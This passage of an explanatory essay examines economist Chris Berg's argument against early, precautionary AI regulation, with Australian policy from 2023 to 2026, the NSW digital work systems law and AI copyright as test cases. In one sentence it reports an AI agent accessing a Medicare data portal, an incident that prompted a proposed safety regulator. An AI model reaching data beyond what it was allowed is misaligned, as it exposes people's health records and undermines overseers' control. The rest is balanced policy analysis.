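# Chris Berg's case against precautionary AI regulation

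## Who Chris Berg is and what permissionless innovation means

Chris Berg is a professor of economics at RMIT University in Melbourne and a prominent Australian free-market writer. He argues that governments know too little about artificial intelligence (AI) to regulate it heavily in advance, and that people should be free to experiment with it first. Supporters call this position permissionless innovation. Under it, people may by default build and use new technologies without prior approval, and governments deal with problems as they appear. Opponents often appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows action against a possible serious harm before there is proof of it. Between 2023 and 2025, the Australian government moved towards binding rules for AI and then away from them.

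### Career and books

Berg studied history and politics at the University of Melbourne and later took a doctorate in economics and finance at RMIT. In between, he worked mostly outside universities. He was a senior fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank in Melbourne, from 2004 to 2017, according to The Conversation's profile *Chris Berg*, and wrote columns for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the newspaper publisher Fairfax Media, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Chris Berg*. At RMIT he co-founded the Blockchain Innovation Hub in 2017 and co-directed it through 2024. According to Trinity College's *Professor Chris Berg*, he has appeared before more than twenty government and parliamentary inquiries, and he sat on the committees that guided the federal National Blockchain Roadmap from 2019 to 2022.

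*The Libertarian Alternative* (2016) is part of his political writing. *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020), which he wrote with his RMIT colleagues Darcy Allen and Sinclair Davidson, connects that politics to technology. In his speech at the book's launch, Berg (2020) said that the free-market movement had relied on changing laws and persuading the public, and had "spent too much time begging the state for its liberties back". The book instead proposes building freedoms directly, with encryption, blockchains and other tools that governments find hard to control. Berg's model was Uber, which he said broke down taxi regulation by (metaphorical) force.

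He also gave the harder example of 3D-printed guns. Anyone in Australia can download a design and make at home a firearm that they could not legally buy. Berg acknowledged that this might make his listeners uncomfortable. The example supports the claim that technology has made some laws unworkable. Berg's work also claims that such laws were harmful to begin with, which is a separate point, because a law can be hard to enforce and still be worth having.

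The 2020 book covers AI as one technology among several. The co-authors recommend responding to its harms with what they call adversarial liberty, which means countering a harmful tool by building a better one. They would respond to deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) with detection software before turning to legislation.

Most of Berg's academic research in these years concerned blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep consistent without a central owner. He and his colleagues call it an institutional technology because it gives strangers a new way to keep agreements with one another. The research index IDEAS lists a 2020 article by Berg and four co-authors in the journal *Research Policy* on what such technologies imply for innovation policy.

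The word "institutional" comes from institutional economics, the study of the rules under which people deal with each other. These include formal rules, such as contract law and property rights, and unwritten customs. Institutional economists pay close attention to transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to trade with, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A rule can lower these costs, as food safety law does when it lets a shopper buy milk without testing it, or raise them so much that an exchange or an experiment never happens. Nobody can later measure what such an experiment would have produced. An institutional economist will therefore ask how a proposed AI law affects people who might have tried something new, as well as how much it reduces the harm in question.

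That way of thinking does not by itself favour fewer rules. To reach free-market conclusions, Berg also needs the premise that regulators are badly placed to tell useful rules from costly ones.

His recent books apply the same approach to AI. In *Institutional Acceleration* (2025), Allen, Berg and Jason Potts group AI with blockchain, quantum computing, cryptography and low-earth-orbit infrastructure. They argue that these technologies change how people coordinate economic activity, more through their combination than through any one of them. Berg's *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* (2026) is his longest work on AI, with chapters on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) and on "doomerism". Its published description recommends polycentric governance, in which many bodies share authority, and contrasts this with "precautionary control". His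 other writing on AI appears in columns, interviews and joint submissions, including one in New South Wales in 2023.

Berg also said that AI could be the greatest productivity-enhancing technology since the Industrial Revolution, in a livestreamed discussion reported in Queensland Economy Watch's *AI, Productivity, and "Infinite Intelligence"* (2025). He cited studies in which tools like ChatGPT raised white-collar workers' productivity by 17 to 45 per cent. Those figures describe particular workers using particular tools, and a whole economy may gain much less. Berg's high expectations matter to his argument because people lose more from a year of delay if the technology would do more good.

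### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Berg and his co-authors draw on Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer defined permissionless innovation as the idea that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies and business models by default. His main reason was that people learn from these experiments. Engineers improve a product by trying it, seeing how it fails and correcting it, so a rule that forbids use until the product is safe also prevents some of the learning that would have made it safer. For the same reason, rules written against predicted harms will miss the harms that nobody predicted. Thierer also worried about rules that outlive their purpose, and cited a 2017 Deloitte survey that found US authorities had never updated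 68 per cent of federal regulations.

Thierer allowed exceptions to the default. He would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons met that test, and perhaps some police uses of algorithmic profiling did too. He wanted courts, product recalls and consumer protection law to keep working as before.

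How much Thierer concedes here depends on how one reads his list. Because it ends in "or", a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it were unlikely, and that would support much of the case for regulating advanced AI. Yet Thierer also wrote that critics must prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, which is much harder to do for an event that has never happened. He published the essay in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and judged that the vast majority of AI technologies were nothing like weapons.

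His account of the precautionary principle is less generous. He described it as holding back innovations until their creators can prove that they will not cause "any theoretical harms". Some versions come close to this, but others require far less. The usual example of a weak version is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that follows this wording must still consider what a measure costs, and may do nothing if the cost is too high.

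Strong versions of the precautionary principle create a duty to act, shift the burden of proof, or both. Thierer quoted the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. The strictest version is a ban that lasts until the developer demonstrates safety.

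Thierer's best-known arguments apply mostly to that far end. He borrowed Thomas Aquinas's point that a captain who cared only about preserving his ship would keep it in port forever. This is an argument against rules that consider only the danger of sailing, but it has little force against rules that require the captain to inspect the hull first, and many AI proposals are milder rules of this kind.

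### The knowledge problem

The premise about regulators comes from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that nobody ever holds all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which customer will accept a substitute. The people who know these facts often could not write them down for a central office, and the facts would be out of date by the time the office acted.

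Hayek's own example was tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive. A firm that packs food in tins may know nothing about the mine or the new use, but it sees the price and starts to economise, perhaps by moving some of its products into glass jars. Its manager knows which products will keep in glass. A planner who wanted to order the same adjustment would need that fact from this firm, and a similar fact from every other user of tin. With prices, nobody has to collect these facts, because each user needs to know only that tin now costs more.

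Hayek was writing against central planning. His argument does not apply directly to regulation, because a regulator who sets a safety standard needs to know less than someone planning a whole economy. The argument also relies on prices, which convey scarcity well but may convey very little about harm to people outside the transaction. It applies more easily to rules that require officials to predict how people will use a technology than to rules against harms that officials can already describe.

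### Advance rules and after-the-fact rules

Lawyers and economists separate rules by when they apply. Advance (*ex ante*) rules must be met before a product is built or released, while after-the-fact (*ex post*) rules, such as liability and fraud law, apply once harm has occurred. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic advisory body, used cars as an example in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024). Manufacturers have to meet standards before they sell a vehicle, and drivers need a licence before they drive it. If something goes wrong later, manufacturers face recalls and liability claims, and drivers may face criminal charges. The Commission expected AI to need a similar mix of rules.

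Thierer generally prefers after-the-fact remedies because they leave people free to experiment. But these remedies work only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, and if compensation or punishment is an adequate response. The Commission made a related point when it said that negligence and consumer law may be enough where harms are "reversible and compensable". For example, someone refused a loan because of a faulty program can in principle get redress from a court. A court can do much less about harm that is very large or permanent.

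The Commission came close to Berg's position on advance rules. It described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing, which spreads across most industries and keeps gaining new uses. Because many of those uses are still unknown, it warned that regulation based on "speculated harms" would probably be too broad and would damage productivity. It also wanted governments to compare AI with the realistic alternative. They would judge a self-driving car, for example, against a safe, licensed human driver, not a world without road deaths. But the paper dealt with existing AI tools and explicitly excluded artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking). The Commission's advice therefore supports Berg well on ordinary business software but much less on the most advanced systems.

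### Australian policy from 2023 to 2025

The federal government opened its consultation on Safe and Responsible AI in 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and published an interim response in January 2024. Later that year the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic recalled the view that companies could develop technology without government intervention and said "those days are well and truly over".

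Under the proposal, organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to assess the risks, test their systems, tell people when they were dealing with AI and make sure a person could take over. Husic gave hiring software as an example of high risk, because it has discriminated by race, gender and age. He had not decided whether to amend existing laws, pass framework legislation or write an Australian AI act, and he would not yet say whether there would be fines. A voluntary standard took effect immediately.

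These were advance rules, but as Husic described them they were not model licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before building or releasing an AI model. A company could have gone ahead without approval as long as it did the testing. A duty to test fits poorly into Thierer's choice between permission and no permission.

The guardrails never became law. In July 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) listed them and the 2023 consultation among several initiatives that "went nowhere". Husic had left the portfolio in May 2025, and by August the Productivity Commission was advising the government to start with existing laws. In *Regulating AI the right way* (2025), commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson put the likely benefit of AI to Australia at $116 billion over a decade, or about $4,300 a person, and called that figure relatively conservative.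 They pointed out that the law already covers fraud, discrimination and negligence. They wrote that the government should fix any gaps that AI exposed, and consider new AI laws only if it was certain that this approach no longer worked.

That makes AI-specific law a last resort, but King and Abramson still wanted existing rules strengthened where necessary and regulators with the means to enforce them, rather than less regulation overall. Others doubted that restraint would bring certainty. The Human Technology Institute's *AI, productivity and regulatory certainty* (September 2025) warned that a deliberately permissive approach might speed up adoption but could leave harms under-regulated and lead to hasty rules later.

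The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* that the plan ruled out a standalone AI statute and relied instead on existing privacy, consumer, competition and workplace laws, enforced by their current regulators. The government also gave $29.9 million to an Australian AI Safety Institute. Amir describes the institute's role as advisory. It can test models before release, but he argues that testing will not constrain risk unless the institute also has the authority to delay or refuse deployment. In 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed AI safety mandates, and The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) gathers academic responses to them.

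## Why Berg thinks regulators know too little to act early

In December 2023, during a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI, Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) argued against early regulation of generative AI in *Submission of RMIT Researchers*. Generative AI produces text, images and computer code. ChatGPT was then a year old, and an open letter had called for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

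### The argument of the 2023 submission

The co-authors' reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Generative AI is a general-purpose technology that a wide variety of industries can use.
2. Nobody yet knows its best uses, and its benefits will spread thinly across the economy and over many years.
3. Businesses will discover those uses by experiment.
4. The harms are visible now, while most of the benefits lie in the future.
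5. Governments that act now will therefore give the harms too much weight and restrict too much.

The claims about unknown uses and experiment apply Hayek's knowledge problem to a new technology, and the Productivity Commission reasoned similarly in 2024. The conclusion about governments, however, predicts how officials will behave, and the co-authors give no evidence for that prediction.

Lane told a hearing in March 2024 that most of the submission addresses four worries that audiences kept raising with the co-authors: hallucinations, bias, jobs and competition (NSW Parliament, 2024). He and Jason Potts spoke for the RMIT group, and Berg was not on the panel.

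Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. The co-authors argue that people misunderstand the technology when they expect it to retrieve facts like a search engine. A generative model makes predictions, and the randomness that makes its output inventive also makes some of it wrong. The co-authors expect users to learn this, check what they read and turn on features such as web browsing. That advice suits someone who can check the answer and who suffers the consequences of a mistake, but it helps less when a patient's clinic relies on a faulty AI summary.

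Their answer on bias is similar. A model picks up prejudices from the internet text in its training data, and the people whose feedback developers use to correct it may add their own. No unbiased model is available, so the co-authors want users to ask "biased compared to what?" and to decide which biases they can accept for a given purpose. An employer, for example, would compare hiring software with a human interviewer, not a perfect judge. The comparison is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the user, so a job applicant whom the software rejects has no say in which biases the employer accepts.

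The co-authors expected AI to replace tasks more than whole occupations. They called the work co-production between person and machine, because someone still had to write the prompt, know which problems were worth solving and judge the answer. They also saw competition among the underlying models, among the interfaces to those models and among the applications that other firms build on top. ChatGPT and Bing, for instance, ran on the same model but offered different products.

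### Licensing, lock-in and capture

The co-authors feared that regulation would damage this competition. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI had proposed to the US Congress that companies should need a licence to build AI. The co-authors responded that model licensing carries "a significant risk of regulatory lock-in and capture" and could concentrate power in the industry. Licensing is still being proposed in Australia, where Donnelly (2026), secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called for a licensing regime on behalf of the union movement in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*.

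The submission names these two risks without explaining how they arise. Lock-in occurs when a rule fixes today's technology in place. To issue licences, a regulator has to define what counts as a model and choose the tests it must pass. Developers then design their models to pass those tests, and a later design that does not fit them is at a disadvantage even if it is safer. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which favours rare and modest legal change, premature regulation may "lock in early designs" and stifle experimentation.

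Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, told the March 2024 hearing that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act had kept revising their definition of AI as the technology changed. The definition at the time depended on whether a system "infers", and she thought it was unclear whether large language models did. She concluded that lawmakers should begin with the values they want to protect, such as freedom from discrimination. She therefore shared the RMIT group's doubts about rules written specifically for AI, but she wanted legislators to update existing laws, including discrimination law.

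Regulatory capture can happen through cost and expertise. Testing and paperwork take a small share of a large company's revenue but may use up a start-up's entire budget, so established firms can easily accept a licensing requirement that keeps rivals out. Those firms also employ many of the people who understand the technology, and a regulator will tend to rely on their advice. Open-source developers face a further difficulty because they publish models for anyone to download and modify, and they cannot vouch for what others later do with them. The co-authors want both open and closed models to thrive, and they worry that regulation would favour closed ones.

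This is a good argument against a licence that every developer must hold, but it is weaker against one that applies only above a high threshold of size or capability, because most start-ups would not need it. Large firms can also capture a regulator by lobbying for weak rules, so the danger of capture is not by itself a reason for fewer rules.

The co-authors do accept some regulation. They write that "thoughtful regulation" should protect consumers and society while leaving room for many kinds of model. They do not say which rules would qualify, or whether any could apply before a product's release.

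### Productivity and jobs

The case against early rules also depends on the size of AI's benefits. The submission relies on a 2023 experiment with management consultants, published by Harvard Business School. Consultants who used AI finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced results of 40 per cent higher quality. Berg and his co-authors describe these gains as "across-the-board", but the researchers measured them on tasks they judged to be within the AI's abilities. On a task they chose because it lay outside those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

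By August 2025 Berg was citing gains of 17 to 45 per cent, in a livestream with the economists Gene Tunny and John Humphreys. According to Tunny's account on Queensland Economy Watch, Berg welcomed the federal government's wait-and-see approach because it gave Australia a chance to capture the benefits sooner. The notes for *AI's Economic Disruption*, an episode of Tunny's podcast Economics Explored, summarise the advice as "cautiously" avoiding regulation to maximise the gains. A Senate committee had recommended the opposite, dedicated legislation on high-risk uses, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). The government has since moved away from waiting. It proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

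Berg also told the livestream that AI provides "effectively infinite intelligence". Tunny disagreed, suggesting to Berg that AI could synthesise vast amounts of existing knowledge but that true intelligence involves solving new problems, though he agreed that AI was an extraordinary advance. Even if AI can solve new problems well, cheap intelligence raises output only as far as the rest of the production process can keep up.

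Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this effect in software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The newest tools are agents that can complete an assigned task without supervision. Developers who used these as well as the earlier tools made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced only 30 per cent more finished releases. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers also found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

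Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and manage its release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code is a poor substitute for human review. As an illustration, suppose that code and review have equal weight at one stage of production, and that both start at 1. The standard formula for this elasticity is then:

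output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while review stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

These results are consistent with the figures Berg cited. Demirer and colleagues report that most studies of particular tasks find gains of 15 to 50 per cent, and 30 per cent more releases is a large increase. But the results count against using a worker's gain on a task to forecast the effect on the economy. They may not apply to other industries, and they exclude software that companies write for internal use. Berg could also reply that firms get past bottlenecks by reorganising, which takes experiment, and that a law requiring human review at every stage would make the bottleneck permanent.

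The submission's prediction that robots would not take jobs en masse has held up in part. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examined US payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and it seems to have grown mainly because employers hired fewer young people.

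Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. Co-production therefore describes some occupations much better than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used.

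Even if AI is the cause, there are remedies other than restricting it early. Potts told the New South Wales hearing that government had a role in making sure people harmed by the disruption were compensated or able to adapt. Berg's own expectations had changed by 2025, when he said highly educated professionals might face more disruption than low-skilled workers.

### How the submission defines precaution

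Most critics of permissionless innovation don't name Berg, and some wrote before the submission existed, but one of their complaints applies to it directly. Allen and colleagues write that the precautionary principle "involves overweighting the current tangible harms" of a technology and underweighting its future benefits. This definition makes precaution always a mistake, so nobody could defend it.

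The submission here cites Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus Center). But the book defines precaution as a burden of proof on developers, which a government might have good reasons to impose. Thierer also conceded in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Tech Liberation, 2017) that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest.

In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, Rosner and Bakir (2021) studied how both ideas developed. They present their findings in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, where they object that some policymakers portray precaution as close to luddism and offer a false choice between innovation and regulation. Their counterexample was the EU's draft AI law, which would have banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and relied on voluntary codes of conduct for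 systems that were not high-risk.

Berg's side can repair the argument by replacing the definition with a prediction that ministers will restrict too much. Ministers have a reason to do so, because voters may blame them for an AI scandal but cannot blame them for a useful product that never appeared. This is plausible, but the Australian evidence is mixed. The government's proposal for a regulator after the Medicare incident fits the prediction, but its earlier decision to abandon mandatory guardrails does not, because the harms that had prompted them, such as discrimination by hiring software, were already visible.

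### Whether ignorance favours waiting

If nobody knows the best uses of AI, nobody knows its worst uses either, so this ignorance is a reason to doubt both early rules and the safety of waiting. To use it as an argument for permitting AI, Berg must also assume that governments can correct a mistaken permission more easily than a mistaken restriction.

That premise is doubtful where systems depend on one another. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), a failure in AI connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other safety-critical systems. Policymakers may therefore have to act on incomplete information, for example by changing safety standards if interim tests indicate a dangerous capability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support precaution in such cases.

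The best reply for Berg is that a government learns much more about a product by allowing it than by forbidding it, because it can see what the product does and restrict it later. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, write in *Radical Optionality* that officials cannot use the precautionary principle to decide what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. They add that strict rules may push development into countries with less oversight. But LawAI describes their remedy as research and policy that preserve flexibility while the future of AI remains uncertain, which involves more than waiting.

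The reply works well for a chatbot that gives bad shopping advice, because people will notice the problem and the company can fix it, but it fails if the first serious mistake is catastrophic.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, an English scholar of technology, described the problem of timing almost fifty years ago. He wrote that while change is still easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) apply this dilemma to Australian policy in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

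Collingridge's point about foresight supports Berg's case, but his point about cost weakens it. A hospital can easily turn down an AI system before buying it. Once the hospital has trained staff on the system and built its records around it, removing it may cost more than tolerating its faults. The same happens across an economy when many organisations depend on one technology.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address the dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible, or researchers can try to predict much earlier how a technology might develop, including what would happen without regulation. The knowledge problem gives reason to doubt such predictions, so flexible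 regulation fits Berg's argument better.

He can also reply that laws become entrenched too. A detailed statute may outlast the technology its drafters had in mind, whereas judges can apply general laws on negligence or consumer protection to new products. But judges can do this only when cases reach court, so general law will adapt slowly while cases are rare. Bello y Villarino and Fraser report that Australia has had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer or discrimination law. They also point out that complex, partly autonomous systems make it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

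### Whether clear rules speed adoption

Berg's case assumes that early rules slow the use of AI. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, argue that a lack of clear rules can also slow it. The Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research body, produced the paper jointly.

They begin with the cost of adoption. A bank that wants to use AI in lending has to retrain staff and redesign its procedures, and it cannot recover most of that money if a later law forbids the system. If the bank does not know what the law will require, it may do better to wait. Federal restraint may also lead the states to write different rules. When the paper appeared, New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their workplace surveillance laws.

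The evidence is indirect, since it comes largely from studies of how general economic and policy uncertainty affects investment. The paper also supports Berg in part. Brennan and colleagues warn that detailed AI-specific rules, like those in the EU, could become outdated quickly, discourage low-risk uses and burden new entrants most. They prefer technology-neutral law, which applies the same standards whether or not a firm uses AI, with exceptions only where there is a strong case.

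Berg could accept much of this, since he and his co-authors allow for consumer protection. But Brennan and colleagues also want well-resourced regulators who issue guidance and apply the law consistently, which requires a government to do more than wait. They accept that a credible and consistent permissive policy could encourage firms to reorganise around AI. Those conditions are hard to meet in Australia, because the federal government has proposed mandatory guardrails, abandoned them and then proposed a regulator.

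## Two laws he fought over: workplace software and copyright

In August 2025 Berg wrote columns on two Australian disputes over AI. One was about a New South Wales bill on software that manages workers, and the other was about whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. Both columns apply his general argument to particular laws, which makes the argument easier to test.

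### The New South Wales bill

The New South Wales government introduced its workplace rules in early August 2025, as part of a larger bill on workers compensation. The rules covered "digital work systems". According to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, the bill defined these as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation, online platform or software. Warehouses use such systems to set targets for staff, and delivery companies use them to assign orders to riders.

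Businesses would have had to make sure that these systems did not create health and safety risks. They would also have had to help union officials inspect the systems, as HSF Kramer's *Further WHS reforms* explains. These officials hold permits to enter a workplace when they suspect a breach of safety law.

Berg attacked the bill on 14 August in a column, The Spectator Australia's *The Minns AI disaster* (2025), named after the state's premier, Chris Minns. He conceded that being digitally managed and monitored by an employer sounds "pretty dystopian", but he called the bill "a recklessly broad bid for union control over workplaces" and made four objections:

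- The definition covered almost any way a business uses computers to assign work, including Microsoft Teams, Slack and email. Even a calendar invitation could be grounds for a union inspection.
- Researchers cannot yet explain why an AI model gives one output and not another, so any manager who used ChatGPT would be inviting scrutiny.
- Existing laws already dealt with excessive workloads, surveillance and discrimination.
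- Businesses would cut their work-allocation software off from their other systems, or stop using it.

Berg also compared the bill with a debate in the 1970s, under Malcolm Fraser's federal government, when, he wrote, unions wanted businesses to have to consult them before introducing computers. In both cases he saw new technology being used as "a ploy for union control over business". Later events weaken the comparison. In 1984 the federal arbitration commission decided the Termination, Change and Redundancy case, which led to a duty to consult workers about major technological change, and computers spread through Australian offices anyway. But that duty applied only once an employer had decided on the change, so the episode isn't evidence of what a stronger union power would have done.

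### How the enacted law compares with his objections

The digital work rules were dropped from the workers compensation bill. The government reintroduced them as a separate bill in November 2025, and Parliament passed it on 12 February 2026. Under the Act, a business must consider whether allocating work with a digital system leads to excessive workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or to unlawful discrimination. Hamilton Locke puts the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of safety duties at about $11.15 million.

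Legislators partly addressed Berg's first objection by deleting "software" from the definition, because of concerns that it could capture email and messaging, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. But they kept the word "algorithm", and Berg had already pointed out that all software is made of algorithms. The duty is also loosely worded. The version that went to the upper house, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), requires a business to consider the risks of allocating work "by or using" a digital work system. A manager who assigns a task through an online calendar is arguably using one.

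Lawyers still disagree about how far the definition goes. Holding Redlich, in *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026), reads it as covering any software that allocates work, while Mallesons treats its reach as a key open issue, so Berg's complaint about the drafting largely stands. His example is less convincing, because a union official must suspect a breach of safety law and can inspect only the systems relevant to it, and one calendar invitation would rarely be enough to justify an inspection.

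The objection about unexplained outputs is weaker. The Act requires businesses to manage risks, and they can often do that without knowing how a model reached its answer. For example, an employer can see that a rostering program has given someone a 70-hour week and correct the roster. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* expects compliance to depend partly on whether a business can explain how its system allocates work in practice. That explanation covers what data the system uses and who can overrule it. Berg has a better case on discrimination, where a worker may want the reason for a single decision and the model cannot reliably supply one. But that limitation is also a good reason for employers to be careful about letting a model make the decision.

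The government partly agreed with Berg about existing law. According to Mallesons' *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, the responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, told Parliament that the general safety duty "already captures risks associated with digital technologies" and that the bill would remove ambiguity. The inspections were not entirely new either. SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, says in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one.

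The Act gives them a new power to require "reasonable assistance". This could matter a great deal in practice, since they can't inspect a password-protected system unless someone logs in. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to $66,770. Business groups fear that officials will gain access to internal emails, payroll and personnel files. Still, Berg's third objection is in tension with his first. If earlier law already covered the same matters, the Act's new burden comes mostly from the assistance power and is smaller than he suggests in his column.

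The Act also limits that power. Permit holders must give at least 48 hours' notice and cannot use the power until SafeWork NSW has published guidelines. A business does not have to give any help that would break another law. The upper house added a requirement for public consultation on the guidelines. It also added a review after twelve months, which should appeal to someone who wants governments to learn from experience, because it must examine whether the changes have had adverse outcomes.

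Berg wrote that unions want a veto over technologies that threaten jobs, and that the bill went "a long way" towards that goal. The Act contains no veto. His fear better fits a later proposal by Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher. Their May 2026 opinion article, *Our AI bosses must respect human laws and dignity*, is based on their report for the John Curtin Research Centre. They propose requiring employers to reach an agreement with their workforce on any AI system that materially affects hiring, rostering, discipline or dismissal. If an employer could not use a system without that agreement, workers could block the system by refusing to sign.

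### The case for the law

The law's supporters began with harms workers had already reported. NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* describes apps that penalised workers for taking breaks or for avoiding an unsafe delivery route. It also counts more than 366 incidents involving gig food delivery riders, including seven deaths in the state. The government does not say how many of these resulted from an app's instructions, so it is unclear from the figures how much software adds to the danger of the work.

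In a speech on the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*, Nathan Hagarty (2026), a government member of parliament, criticised a Woolworths proposal to discipline warehouse staff who missed rigid targets set by an algorithm. He said the bill banned no technology. He also wanted laws in place "before the technology gets out of hand", a precautionary argument of the kind Berg opposes.

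The idea predates the current wave of AI products. Hamilton Locke traces it to a parliamentary committee that in 2022 recommended safety rules for software that allocates work. Hayek's knowledge problem is a weak objection to this part of the law, because legislators could ask the people who already worked under rostering and delivery apps. It is a stronger objection to a definition that also covers AI tools whose uses in management are still developing.

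Supporters and opponents agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Dyrenfurth and colleagues reject a separate legal system for AI, and they praise the Act for making employers responsible rather than regulating the technology itself. They object to how employers introduce new systems. At one large retailer's warehouse, some staff had a few days' warning of an automated loading system and no instruction manuals, and there was no manual process to fall back on when the internet failed.

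### Whether businesses are avoiding AI

No one can test Berg's prediction yet, because the main duties had not started by mid-2026. SafeWork NSW was then consulting on its guidelines, and the duties begin at least a month after it publishes them.

One early sign in his favour is Master Electricians' *Digital work systems to become regulated in NSW* (2026), a trade association notice that advises members to be cautious about how far they rely on AI to direct or control work. The notice does not show what electrical businesses did, and its advice may reflect the kind of caution that legislators wanted. Mallesons recommends that employers audit their systems and keep a person overseeing them, which costs money but does not mean giving the systems up. The costs could be considerable, since Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) warns that some businesses may have to change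 their computer systems, purchasing and record-keeping.

Dyrenfurth and colleagues report that Microsoft, whose Teams software Berg used as an example, has voluntarily signed an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) on introducing AI at work. So at least one large technology company thinks it can work with unions on AI, although a voluntary agreement is easier to accept than a compulsory inspection.

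The best test would be to compare businesses in New South Wales with similar ones in Victoria, before and after the duties begin. Politics may make that comparison unreliable. The New South Wales opposition has promised to repeal the law, so some businesses may put off decisions until after the next election. Other states may also adopt similar rules. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that a national safety review in October 2026 proposed new protections from AI at work.

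### Berg's column on copyright

The copyright dispute began on 5 August 2025, when the Productivity Commission suggested an exception for text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of material. This includes collecting works to train an AI model. Under an exception like the EU's, copyright owners who had made a work lawfully accessible could not charge an extra royalty for this use, as Allens' *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders* (2025) explains. Australian law currently allows "fair dealing" only for specific purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting. These are unlikely to cover commercial training, according to Thomsons' *Copyright and AI training in Australia*.

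Berg addressed the question that month in a column for the *Australian Financial Review*. He argued that models learn from works rather than copy them, that the temporary copies made in training resemble a web browser's cache, and that restricting training would help China. He treated downloading pirated books as a separate matter.

### Whether models copy

In training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely. Over a vast number of passages, the weights capture general patterns of language and fact. "Learning" is a fair description of this for most books.

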